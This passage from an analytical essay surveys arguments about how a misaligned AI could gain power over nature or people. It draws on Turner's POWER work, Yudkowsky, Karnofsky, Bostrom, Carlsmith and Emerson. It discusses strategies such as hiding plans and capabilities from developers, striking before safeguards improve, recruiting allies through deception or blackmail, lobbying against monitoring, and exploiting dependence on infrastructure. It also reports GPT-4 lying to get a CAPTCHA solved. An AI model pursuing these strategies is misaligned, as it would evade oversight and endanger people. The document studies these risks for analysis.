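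For far-sighted agents, with γ at 0.99, the rule that let agents get in each other's way made the conflict worse, and the correlation went from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. It benefited from being able to trap the human, though its goals had nothing to do with the human's. Harris and Suo saw no sign of this advantage when γ was below about 0.9, and it appeared rather abruptly above that. Far-sightedness alone didn't make the conflict worse, since without the rule the far-sighted agents were less opposed than the short-sighted ones.

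These experiments give some reason to expect conflict between agents with unrelated goals, but one limitation is that the human never adapts to the AI. Turner defines POWER by the best an agent could do, whereas Harris and Suo measured the human's POWER by how well it did with habits it had learned before the AI arrived. The human would probably lose less if it could adapt, but we can't tell how much less.

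A frozen human also can't resist, so to the AI it is part of nature. It won't hide its plans, threaten the AI or offer it a deal. Real people would do all of these things, and it isn't obvious whether this would make conflict more or less likely. Retaliation would make trapping someone worse for the AI, but fear of retaliation might give the AI a reason to do it sooner. The AI in the model also learns against the human's exact habits, so neither agent is uncertain about what the other will do.

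The figure of 0.2 depends on how Harris and Suo mixed the two cases. In their scheme, a correlation of 0.2 means that the AI has exactly the human's goals one time in five and unrelated goals otherwise. An AI whose goals always slightly resembled the human's could have the same correlation and behave quite differently. Harris and Suo warned that the curve depends strongly on the scheme, and warned against using such a correlation to measure alignment in the real world. An AI and a human might agree about most outcomes, but if the AI's favourite outcome is one the human hates, the AI will still try to bring it about.

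Harris and Suo described their evidence as anecdotal, drawn from a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. Harris later announced the release of the software so that others could test the results. Another problem is that all this work treats reward functions as goals. Turner has since added a warning to his own copy of the post with Stavrianos, calling this a misconception. He now thinks reward shapes an AI system during training, and the system doesn't necessarily end up wanting reward. An average over random reward functions may therefore be a poor guide to what real AI systems will want.

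### Blocking, hiding and striking first

The landowner gains nothing by damaging a river. But if her power over the town is the difference between her strength and the town's, she can increase it by weakening the town as well as by strengthening herself. Bribing two of the town's ten guards to leave gives her the same advantage as hiring two more, and it may be cheaper. An AI system that had to compete with people or other AI systems would have a similar reason to deny them options, for example by getting hold of computers they might use against it, even if it had no use for the computers itself.

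An agent can lose options by denying them to others. To trap the human, the AI in the maze has to stand at the mouth of the corridor, where it has few options. Harris explained in a comment that the AI still preferred to keep its own options open, but valued being able to block the human if it wanted to. By the same logic, a misaligned system might try to gain the ability to cut off a city's electricity long before it had any reason to do so.

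An agent can sometimes gain by giving up options, as Cortez did when he burned his ships. A reader of the experiments gave the example of a buyer and a seller who would both settle for any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a used car. If the buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, and the seller can verify this, the seller's best choice is to accept $5,000. Turner acknowledged that the formal work on POWER doesn't cover cases where a player gains by making itself unable to back down.

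Secrecy is useful for a related reason. The matcher who shows heads 70% of the time gives its opponent a POWER of 0.4, but the opponent can use that power only if it notices the pattern. The matcher can protect itself by hiding the pattern or by choosing heads and tails at random with equal probability. An AI system planning to act against its makers would have reason to hide the plan, and perhaps its capabilities, because its makers could use that information to stop it. Secrecy is less useful if both sides want the same thing. For example, the landowner and the town both lose if neither can tell whether the other has started work on the reservoir.

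A side that expects to become relatively weaker also has a reason to act early. Suppose an AI system and its makers are in conflict over control of the system, which each values at 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If the system has a 60% chance of winning today, its expected gain from fighting now is 60 − 20 = 40. If its makers are improving their safeguards and its chance will fall to 30% next year, its expected gain from fighting then is only 10. It does better to fight now unless it expects to get more than 40 by waiting peacefully. If the system were getting stronger instead, its makers would have a reason to act first, and the system would have a reason to seem harmless until it was ready.

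Hobbes, in *Excerpts from Leviathan*, describes a similar fear among people. Two men who want something they can't both enjoy become enemies. A man who plants, builds or settles in a good place can expect others to join forces and take it from him, and the invaders then face the same danger from someone else. Hobbes thought this distrust led to war. The side that fears an attack might be willing to wait if it could trust a promise of a large enough share. But an AI system that has hidden its plans and abilities will struggle to get people to trust its promises, and it may have no better reason to trust theirs.

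## The view that mastery of nature is enough

Some of the best-known arguments that misaligned AI could destroy humanity involve a system so good at science and engineering that it can build what it wants and kill or ignore anyone in its way, without ruling a population. Such a system would need nothing from people, so it wouldn't have to trust their promises or get them to trust its own.

### The engineering argument

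Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He starts by claiming that AI is not limited to human ability. His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

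Yudkowsky then argues that physics permits technologies far more powerful than ours, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out how to make them. An internet connection would be enough for the system to affect the world outside its computer. It could use the connection to get a small first piece of technology made, use that piece to build the rest, and so stop depending on human factories and power stations.

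He usually illustrates this with nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of molecules. The system gets someone to do a little laboratory work, which produces machinery that can make more machinery. The products eventually spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Nobody has to obey the system, and hardly anyone learns there was a conflict.

Yudkowsky offers this story as a lower bound on what a very intelligent system could do, so an objection to nanotechnology in particular doesn't refute him. The system might find another way. But readers must then accept that a way exists without seeing it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defend that step by comparing it to chess. We can be sure that a person will lose to Stockfish, a very strong chess program, even though we can't predict its moves, because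 anyone who could predict them would play as well as Stockfish.

The comparison with chess is sound only up to a point, because chess players start with equal forces and Stockfish needs no factories to move its pieces. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the factories, the armies and the electricity supply. A strong player can give up a queen and still beat a beginner, but there is a limit to how much they can give up, and it depends on the opponent. The argument works only if the system's advantage in skill outweighs its disadvantage in everything else.

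### Removal, displacement and denial

In the nanotechnology story, the system removes people, so it needs to know how their bodies work rather than what they believe. Its weapon must reach nearly everyone quickly, because survivors who understand what has happened can fight back.

A system could also destroy people without aiming at them. When a landowner floods a valley to make a reservoir, she drowns the ants there, though she has nothing against them. Yudkowsky's version of this side-effect argument uses a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without hating people, it would make fewer paperclips if it left them alive, because it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips.

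The atoms are probably the least important part of this argument, though they are the most memorable. Human bodies are a tiny share of the matter on Earth, whereas farms and cities take up land, water and sunlight that a growing industry might want. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on this kind of displacement in their book, arguing that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, would want the resources that people need.

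How quickly displacement became dangerous would depend on how fast the system's industry grew. *The Industrial Explosion*, by researchers at the organisation Forethought, estimates that once AI did all the thinking, robots and factories using current physical technology could double in number about once a year. An industry that covered a thousandth of the world's farmland and doubled every year would cover about 3% of it after five years and all of it after ten. Forethought also suggests that very small machines could eventually double in a week or two, in which case the same ten doublings would take a few months.

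If the land taken doubled every year, people would have most of a decade to object, and halfway through that period they would still have 97% of their farmland. Displacement would kill them only if they had already lost the ability to interfere. It would also require a system whose goals always call for more resources. A system whose goal was to make a thousand paperclips would have little use for the farmland.

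Denial means deliberately taking away what people need to live, such as food, water or breathable air. The usual example is a siege, but besiegers generally want the city to surrender and will let food in once it does. A system that wanted nothing from people would offer no such terms. As Carlsmith noted, indifference could do the same harm. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AI systems' own industry might heat or pollute the planet enough to make it harder for the systems themselves to survive. People would probably suffer first, because they need air and crops.

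Denial works more slowly than a weapon. People can ration food, use up their stores and move, and a government that expects to run out of food in six months has a strong reason to attack the data centres before then. A system that chose denial would need some protection against such an attack.

### Numbers instead of genius

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He thought systems about as capable as people might do this by outnumbering them.

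Karnofsky imagines an AI system that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computers that trained the system could therefore do enough calculation to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Its owners could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and discover cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number could keep growing.

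He assumes that these systems cooperate against humanity, because he is asking only whether an attack would succeed if it happened. Even so, they have a problem that Yudkowsky's system largely avoids. They can't handle physical tools, and if people realise what is happening, they can shut down the sites that house most of the computers.

Karnofsky's solution is an "AI headquarters" where the systems can run computers and factories safely. To get one, they could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment after the takeover, and have these allies rent computers and buy land. They could also take over a company's computers while appearing to do the company's work. Later, the headquarters might have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

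Governments that hold back for this reason are responding to a threat, so the headquarters has power over agents as well as over nature. Karnofsky's argument requires less intelligence of the AI systems than Yudkowsky's does, but it requires them to deal with people much more.

### The helper who doesn't know

Yudkowsky's scenario also includes a person who does the laboratory work, either for payment or because they believe a story, without knowing that the customer is an AI system. Recruiting this person probably takes only ordinary skill, since the system can use their labour for an afternoon without needing their loyalty. Businesses hire contractors without telling them what a job is for, and con artists persuade strangers to forward parcels.

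Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. It notes that existing tests ask people to give up at most something small, such as a £20 bonus. But even if the prediction is right, it doesn't cover Yudkowsky's helper, who is doing paid work that looks harmless and doesn't know he is acting against his interests.

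Their advice on preventing misuse is a better reply. They recommend stopping biological attacks at the points where people buy and make dangerous materials, for example by screening orders. A supplier who refuses a suspicious order can stop the plan no matter how willing the helper is.

The number of helpers also matters. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of noticing something odd and reporting it, independently of the others. With five helpers, the chance that nobody reports anything is about 95%, but with 300 it is about 5%. A plan that needs a few errands could therefore work with ordinary dishonesty, while one that needs hundreds of people to build a secret factory probably couldn't. Karnofsky also suggests that AI systems might threaten political leaders or company heads into cooperating, which would take much more than ordinary dishonesty.

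Elsewhere in his list, Yudkowsky mentions a system clever enough to treat people as "manipulable machinery". People would be as predictable to it as the frozen human in Harris and Suo's maze. But treating people this way requires extraordinary social skill, and the engineering argument is more plausible if it doesn't assume that skill.

### Finishing before anyone interferes

An AI system needs at least enough power over agents to keep people from interfering until its weapon is ready or its factories are safe. Yudkowsky expects a misaligned system to get this power by hiding all signs of its real goals until it is almost certain to win.

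In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler explains that the book distinguishes the period when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals from the period when it would succeed if it tried. Every safeguard must already work by the start of the second period. Adler's example of the change is a system that escapes from its developers' computers and spreads across the internet, so nobody can unplug it.

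Karnofsky thinks there would probably be warning signs. But he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together, and then quickly start fighting.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't give important work to a system until it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before it can take over the world. This is a good reason to doubt that a clumsy, literal-minded system would take over, but a system that understood the tests could behave well until it no longer had to.

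Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility but regard deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI systems to detect lies, and add defences outside the system in case these checks miss something. Yudkowsky expects deception to be among the problems that appear only as systems become much more intelligent, when a mistake could be fatal. According to Lawfare's review of the book, one question that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle is whether a misaligned system's attempt to overthrow humanity would succeed.

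The chance of discovery depends on how long the preparations take and how visible they are. A sudden weapon gives people little to notice, but it requires the most advanced engineering. Ordinary robots and factories need much less new science, but they take years to build in plain view. People might welcome the factories, though, so seeing them wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to stop them. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, so the systems may not have to build much in secret.

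### Running the machines alone

Removing people would create another problem for the system, because people now generate its electricity, make its chips and repair its computers. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their machines that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. If AI systems killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would eventually fail too.

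Self-sufficient AI systems would have to repair power stations, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips, and build the machines that do these things. They would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short. They might also have to protect themselves against disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids. They could use existing chips and stockpiles for a while, but they would have to start producing replacements before these wore out or ran out.

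AI Impacts uses this to argue that an AI system would be taking a risk if it killed everyone before it could run its whole supply chain. The argument applies to systems with long-term goals, which need to survive to pursue them. It doesn't cover a system that doesn't mind its own destruction, and AI Impacts mentions human murder-suicides as a reminder that such agents exist. It also doesn't rule out a system killing everyone because it wrongly believed it could manage alone, and then dying itself.

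Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, disputed this forecast in their discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He gave self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

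Lee is more skeptical of robots than of AI's ability to think. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a motor in a robot's elbow may wear out after a few days. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is robots' software rather than their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that workers have but never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra gives two reasons why AI systems might do better. Companies would profit from training them on these jobs while the experts were still alive, and more capable systems might learn an unfamiliar task by reading about it, trying it badly and improving.

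Cotra and Lee both think current AI depends on a large number of people. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's systems takes tens of millions. Lee expects that even a society where AI made all the decisions would need tens of millions of people for physical work, because small jobs that robots can't do turn up everywhere, including in distant mines. Cotra thinks the number might fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest. A system could then remove nearly everyone before it was completely self-sufficient, keeping alive only a few people who were willing or frightened enough to work for it.

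Forethought also expects people to do the physical work at first. In its account of rapid industrial growth, AI systems direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and nanotechnology takes over later. During the first stage, the systems depend on people following their instructions, though wages may be enough to secure their cooperation. Yudkowsky's story avoids this stage by going almost directly to nanotechnology. Cotra and Lee also discuss this shortcut. Cotra says it is hard to be confident that it is very unlikely, while Lee thinks it might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

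### From knowledge to physical control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the events in these stories happen too fast. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, which is close to power over nature. In their view, people became powerful through tools and accumulated knowledge, which take time to produce results. Electric generators were widespread for almost 40 years before factories became much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

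Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between improving AI and putting it to use. AlphaZero could practise Go millions of times in a simulation, where losing did no harm. Self-driving cars had a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because errors on the road can kill people. New scientific and social knowledge may require experiments on people or organisations, and societies limit how many they allow. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a brilliant AI system wouldn't suddenly gain the power to defeat humanity, and people would have time to notice trouble and respond.

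Yudkowsky had already answered part of this objection. He thinks a system much more intelligent than people could learn from much less evidence. The theoretical limit he gives is that an observation supplying one bit of information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. A system choosing among a million equally likely designs could therefore need only 20 perfect yes-or-no experiments, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Testing the designs one at a time would take about half a million attempts on average.

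Twenty experiments could identify the correct design among a million if each ruled out half of the remaining designs, but real experiments can fall far short of this. Measurements contain errors, it may be impossible to devise an experiment that rules out exactly half the designs, and the correct design may not be among the million. Experiments also take time. If each takes a month and depends on the result of the one before, 20 experiments take 20 months. Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments, but it can't avoid the wait for a slow physical process unless it finds a faster one.

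The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect rapid progress, gives another reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. They conclude that self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs a lot of data, and that this could change. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move. The group also argues that the boldest users, especially AI companies, governments and armed forces, will set the pace of adoption. They concede that AI will face more barriers in industry, particularly where it requires robots and new factories.

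Some of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as safety regulations, cautious hospital managers and concern for experimental subjects, slow down only people who obey the rules. A misaligned system working in secret could ignore them, but it would have to do without the equipment, money and workers that come with open approval, and it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. The slow spread of AI through the economy matters most if a system needs that economy to become powerful. If a small hidden project could produce a decisive weapon, we could infer little about the system's rise from the 40 years that factories took to adapt to electricity.

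Progress that starts gradually might speed up later. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive slowly at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. To find out which side is right, someone would have to choose a specific technology and estimate how many experiments and how much equipment and time a very capable AI system would need to develop it. According to Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates*, almost nobody is doing this.

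## The view that AI must first win over or subdue people

An AI system that was very good at designing things would still need someone or something to build them. People own the computers it runs on, staff the factories and laboratories, and can switch the machines off. Some writers conclude that the system would need power over people before it could gain power over nature, because people are both its main obstacle and its main means of acting.

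Butterick, in *Domination*, illustrates this view with HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL can't move around, so it has to use the ship's systems and persuade the astronauts to do everything else, and it needs them to keep believing what it tells them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) claims more generally that a rogue AI would need people to act on the physical world for it until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans. AI may therefore stop needing people at some point, though Cotra and Lee disagree about when.

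### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put social skill beside engineering. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of his sixth chapter, lists six "superpowers" that could be particularly important to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- Intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
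- Social manipulation, for escaping human control, winning support and getting people to act as it wants.
- Hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and for escaping human control.
- Technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Only technology research is mainly a source of power over nature. Social manipulation is power over agents, and money is useful largely because people will do things for it.

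Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of the world. To have a superpower in persuasion, a system would have to outdo every political party, advertiser, church and newspaper put together. But it wouldn't need all six abilities at the start, because a system that was very good at AI research might use that skill to give itself the social skills it lacked.

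In Bostrom's example of a takeover, researchers build an AI system that gradually comes to do most of the work of improving itself. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping from human control if necessary. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. The system relies mostly on deception while it prepares and needs weapons only at the end.

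Bostrom's chapter 6 ends with a part titled "Power over nature and agents", according to *Superintelligence chapter 6* (2017), the notice for a discussion meeting in Stockholm. There he considered a "wise singleton", a patient and careful actor that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. He thought such an actor would need surprisingly little ability to eventually take over much of the reachable universe, and that human intelligence would be enough. If he was right, humanity already has enough power over nature and mainly lacks agreement. An AI system with only human engineering skill could also achieve an enormous amount in time if nobody opposed it, which is a good reason to think that opposition would be its main problem.

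### Carlsmith's mechanisms

Carlsmith drew on Bostrom's list when he described eleven factors that could affect whether a misaligned system gained power. He didn't separate the factors that concern people from those that concern things, but most fit fairly clearly into one group or the other.

| What it acts on | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly people | Secrecy, human labour, social influence | Hiding behind a shell company, hiring workers, lobbying |
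| Mainly things | Automated infrastructure, technology development | Running factories and drones, designing faster computers |
| Either | Hacking, computing power, money, destructive capacity | Building or renting computers, killing people or threatening to |
| The AI systems themselves | Capability enhancement, coordination | Training better versions, sharing information between copies |

The means of gaining power over nature or other agents often depend on people. Someone has to rent out the computers and accept the money. Developing technology may also take laboratories, workers and physical experiments. Carlsmith expects automated infrastructure to be much easier for an AI system to control than infrastructure that needs human labour, so how much an AI system needs to control people depends on how much of the economy already runs without them.

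He lists four ways a misaligned system could get people to work for it. It could pay them, including those willing to do illegal things; promise them wealth, power, health or happiness; persuade them with deception or a moral appeal; or threaten and blackmail them. A system might also seek wider social influence by lobbying against monitoring, steering research towards technology it could use, or supporting a particular party, company, dictator or terrorist group.

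A misaligned AI might spread confusion and mistrust so that institutions respond badly. This is probably easier than winning people over, since the system doesn't need them to agree with it. A landowner who wants a town to approve her dam must persuade a majority, but if she only wants to prevent the town from acting against it, she can keep the council arguing until the dam is finished.

### Allies in high places

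One conclusion is that an AI system that persuaded better than any person would be extremely dangerous. The blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI system that helps several ambitious people try to seize power in a country, giving more help to those who make progress. The author argues that we know a country can be taken over because humans have done it. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the armed forces needed, and Stalin got the atomic bomb this way. An AI system with that much power could order people to build the machines that would let it do without them.

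The author was answering a friend who thought the market for power was close to efficient, meaning that competition leaves few easy gains. The friend added that people, unlike software, notice strange events, adapt and push back. The author replied that revolutions are common and that a would-be ruler can partly engineer them. Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opportunity. An AI system could also wait, and it could make up for bad luck by backing many people at once.

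All the examples are people who succeeded, though the author concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many people also increases the risk of exposure. If each has an independent one in a thousand chance of taking over a country, a system that backs a thousand people has about a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. But if each also has a 1% chance of exposing the system, someone almost certainly will. An investor can buy a thousand risky shares because one company's failure doesn't affect the others, but one exposed conspirator could alert everyone.

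A system might do better to persuade a few people who already have power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets, since their models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a rogue AI could win over a dictator by offering technological or political advantages, then use its influence to get more data centres, less regulation and better robots. A reader of the blog post asked what a persuasive AI would do with power if it still couldn't run civilisation without people. Another answered that it would convince everyone that misalignment was solved, speed up the spread of robots, and then take over.

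A misaligned AI may only need to persuade people to do nothing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI far cleverer than us could persuade people to leave it plugged in. Its operators might need little persuading if it were earning them money.

Opinions differ on how soon AI will persuade this well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suspected the opposite, reasoning that evolution may have made us much better at persuasion than at mathematics because persuading others has long helped people have children. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected persuasion tools to improve slowly while defences against them improved too. He thought this would do some damage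 to how well societies reason together, but not massive damage.

### Numbers, trust and institutions

Other writers also think an AI system would need people's cooperation, but they find this reassuring because a great many people could refuse it. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) rejected what he saw as its assumption that much greater intelligence must bring much greater power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger earlier increase had no such effect. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" He also doubted that a system could outsmart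 "the united efforts of eight billion people" who didn't want it to enslave or exterminate them.

The number of supporters matters so much because no single person can hand over political power. A police officer follows orders partly because she expects her colleagues to follow them too, and a commander loses all power when officers stop expecting this. This is close to Arendt's idea of power as the ability to act in concert. The landowner could win an argument with every town council member and still lose the vote if the members trusted one another more than they trusted her. Trust usually depends on a record that other people can check, which a clever newcomer lacks.

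Money also depends on institutions. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, a reader worried about an AI system that became so good at trading that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets rather than let one trader dominate them. Money in a bank is useful only as long as other people honor it, whereas fuel burns whatever they decide.

Carlsmith also warns that beating the best individual people doesn't imply beating the best groups, especially if the groups have AI systems that do what people intend. He thinks frightening failures could lead governments to ban some kinds of automated system, just as nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to build less nuclear power. But he compares misaligned AI with climate change too, where decades of warnings haven't been enough.

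A related argument is that intelligence alone can't rediscover expertise that exists only inside institutions and people's heads. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* attributes this argument to a critic named Dean, who adds that some systems are so complex that the only way to find out what they will do is to watch them. If a society is such a system, an AI would have to try out its plans on real people, who might notice. The essay accepts both points in principle but denies that they make AI safe. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Edelman conclude that AI, more likely than not, won't take over by playing "3-dimensional chess".

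MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to Davis's review, objects that Bostrom never claimed that intelligence could be infinite or make a system omnipotent. But Bostrom's definition of a superpower does require a system to outdo the rest of the world combined. Anyone who grants that a system has superpowers in strategy and social manipulation has granted most of what Davis doubts, so the main disagreement is about whether any system could get that far ahead.

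Davis's argument is weakest in assuming that people would be "united". Eight billion people have never united behind anything, and a dictator needs the support of only the army, the police and enough officials. A political party that is losing an election, or a country that is losing a war, may gladly accept an AI system's help against its rivals. The appeal to numbers is much less convincing against a system that takes a side in an existing conflict than against one that openly tries to rule on its own behalf.

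Another of Davis's arguments works better for nature than for people. He says that running a machine ten times as fast only saves time, since the slower machine can do the same things if we are willing to wait. This is true of designing a dam. But if the landowner's lawyers can file ten objections while the town answers one, the town can't make up for its slowness by waiting, because the landowner can keep acting in the meantime.

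Davis also proposes giving every machine an off switch that it can't block, such as a hidden device that cuts the power when it receives a signal. This may stop the machine from disabling the switch, but someone still has to decide to send the signal, and the machine could try to persuade that person not to.

### Many copies with ordinary skill

AI may not need superhuman social skill to gain power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a route to power in which AI personal assistants manipulate users' emotions and give them biased information, while users delegate increasingly important tasks to them, including the design of better AI. Eventually the assistants effectively control large corporations. Ngo and colleagues contrast this with a route in which a few systems invent powerful weapons, and report that many researchers worry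 more about a gradual loss of control to millions or billions of copies.

On the gradual route, an AI system can gain control as individual managers decide that it can handle one more task, without anyone having to agree that it should be in charge. Institutions may do little to prevent this, because companies and governments are themselves handing over the work to become more efficient. People may well trust an assistant that has done their accounts correctly for three years, even if they wouldn't trust a clever stranger.

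A crude lie can be enough when little is at stake. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, an early version of GPT-4 tried to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, by telling them it had a visual impairment. Money can also make up for some lack of skill. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 8* thought that a system with no more than human social skill could probably get AI researchers to help improve it if it had plenty of money, which it could earn or steal by hacking.

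AI systems can be copied, an advantage no human persuader has. Bostrom counted this among the "enormous" advantages of AI over biological minds, as Miles Brundage noted in his review of *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, if they did nothing but talk, could give everyone on Earth more than 50 minutes of conversation a day. Even an ordinary salesman would probably sell a lot with that much time for each customer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that AI's advantage over expert persuaders already comes from the speed and amount of information it delivers.

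Even 300 million copies of an AI couldn't vote, sit on a jury or refuse an order to fire on a crowd, so they would have to persuade people who can, or pass themselves off as people. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand copies tell the same story to a thousand clerks, one clerk who sees through it can warn the others. Waiting doesn't always help either, because an AI's chances may shrink while its makers improve their safeguards.

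A system could also be useful to people who already want to change things but don't trust each other. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that five fairly able people with different skills could achieve a lot if they all trusted the same AI. The AI would only have to be a go-between they all liked, not a mastermind.

The system would still have to control its allies after they won. A politician who became a dictator with its help would know better than anyone what it could do for a rival, and he would command the people who could switch it off. Its past help would give it no hold over him, so he would have a reason to keep it running only while he couldn't govern without it.

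## The view that control of infrastructure gives control of people

A politician who can't govern without an AI system has a reason to give it what it needs, even if it never argues with him or threatens him. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, argued more generally in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call man's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men", with nature as the tool. His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Someone who buys an air ticket doesn't gain the power to fly, because the people who own, make or license aeroplanes can refuse to carry him. Other people can also use aeroplanes to bomb him.

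Lewis said he was not complaining that people abuse science, and he did not think public ownership would change his point. A nation that owned its factories in common would still have power over other nations, and its government would still have power over its citizens. Each generation also has power over later ones, which must live with what it leaves them. He expected human nature to be the last thing people learned to control, and a few hundred planners would then decide what billions of people would be like.

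He went too far in claiming that power over nature must always work this way. Anyone who knows that boiling makes water safe to drink can use that knowledge, and nobody can easily take it away. The argument is much stronger for things that some people can withhold and others can't easily do without, such as insulin or a railway.

### Power as dependence

Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned this into a rule. Emerson, a sociologist, thought it meaningless to say that someone has power without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

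P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends on A more when B cares more about the goals that A can help or hinder. B depends on A less when those goals are easier to reach without A, allowing for what B would give up by using the alternatives. Emerson left the exact formula to later research. He added that A has this power even if A never uses it, and that it can extend beyond the thing B needs. For example, someone who depends on a friend for love and respect might follow that friend into crime.

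Suppose an AI system runs a city's power grid, and a blackout costs the city $5 million an hour. If engineers can replace the system in two hours, defying it costs about $10 million, so the city should refuse any demand that would cost more. If they need six months, or about 4,400 hours, defying it costs about $22 billion. The system runs the same grid equally well in both cases, but in the second it could demand over two thousand times as much.

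The real gap would probably be wider. Hospitals can run on their own generators for a while, but after a week without electricity the city would also be short of clean water and food. The city might still refuse, even if giving in looked less harmful, because it could expect another demand if it gave in once.

The city can go from the first case to the second without any change in the system. Suppose the grid company saves money by closing its control room and retiring the engineers who can run the grid by hand. The system then has far more power over the city, though it has learned nothing and been given no new authority.

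The system may also depend on the city for repair crews, spare parts and electricity for its own computers. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage. If a blackout would also shut down the system, and only the city's crews could restart it, neither side might have much of an advantage. Hobbes thought equal powers cancelled each other out. Emerson disagreed, because two sides that depend heavily on each other can each still strongly influence what the other does.

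Under Emerson's rule, the weaker side can restore the balance in four ways. The city can need less electricity, for instance by insulating its buildings. It can keep a trained crew and a second control system. It can make the system value something that only the city provides. It can also take away the system's alternatives, perhaps by agreeing with nearby cities that none of them will use a system that has cut one of them off. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side comes to mind the demands less. Residents might decide that they never wanted a say in how the grid is run. They would then feel better about giving way, but the system could still make new demands.

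### Chokepoints

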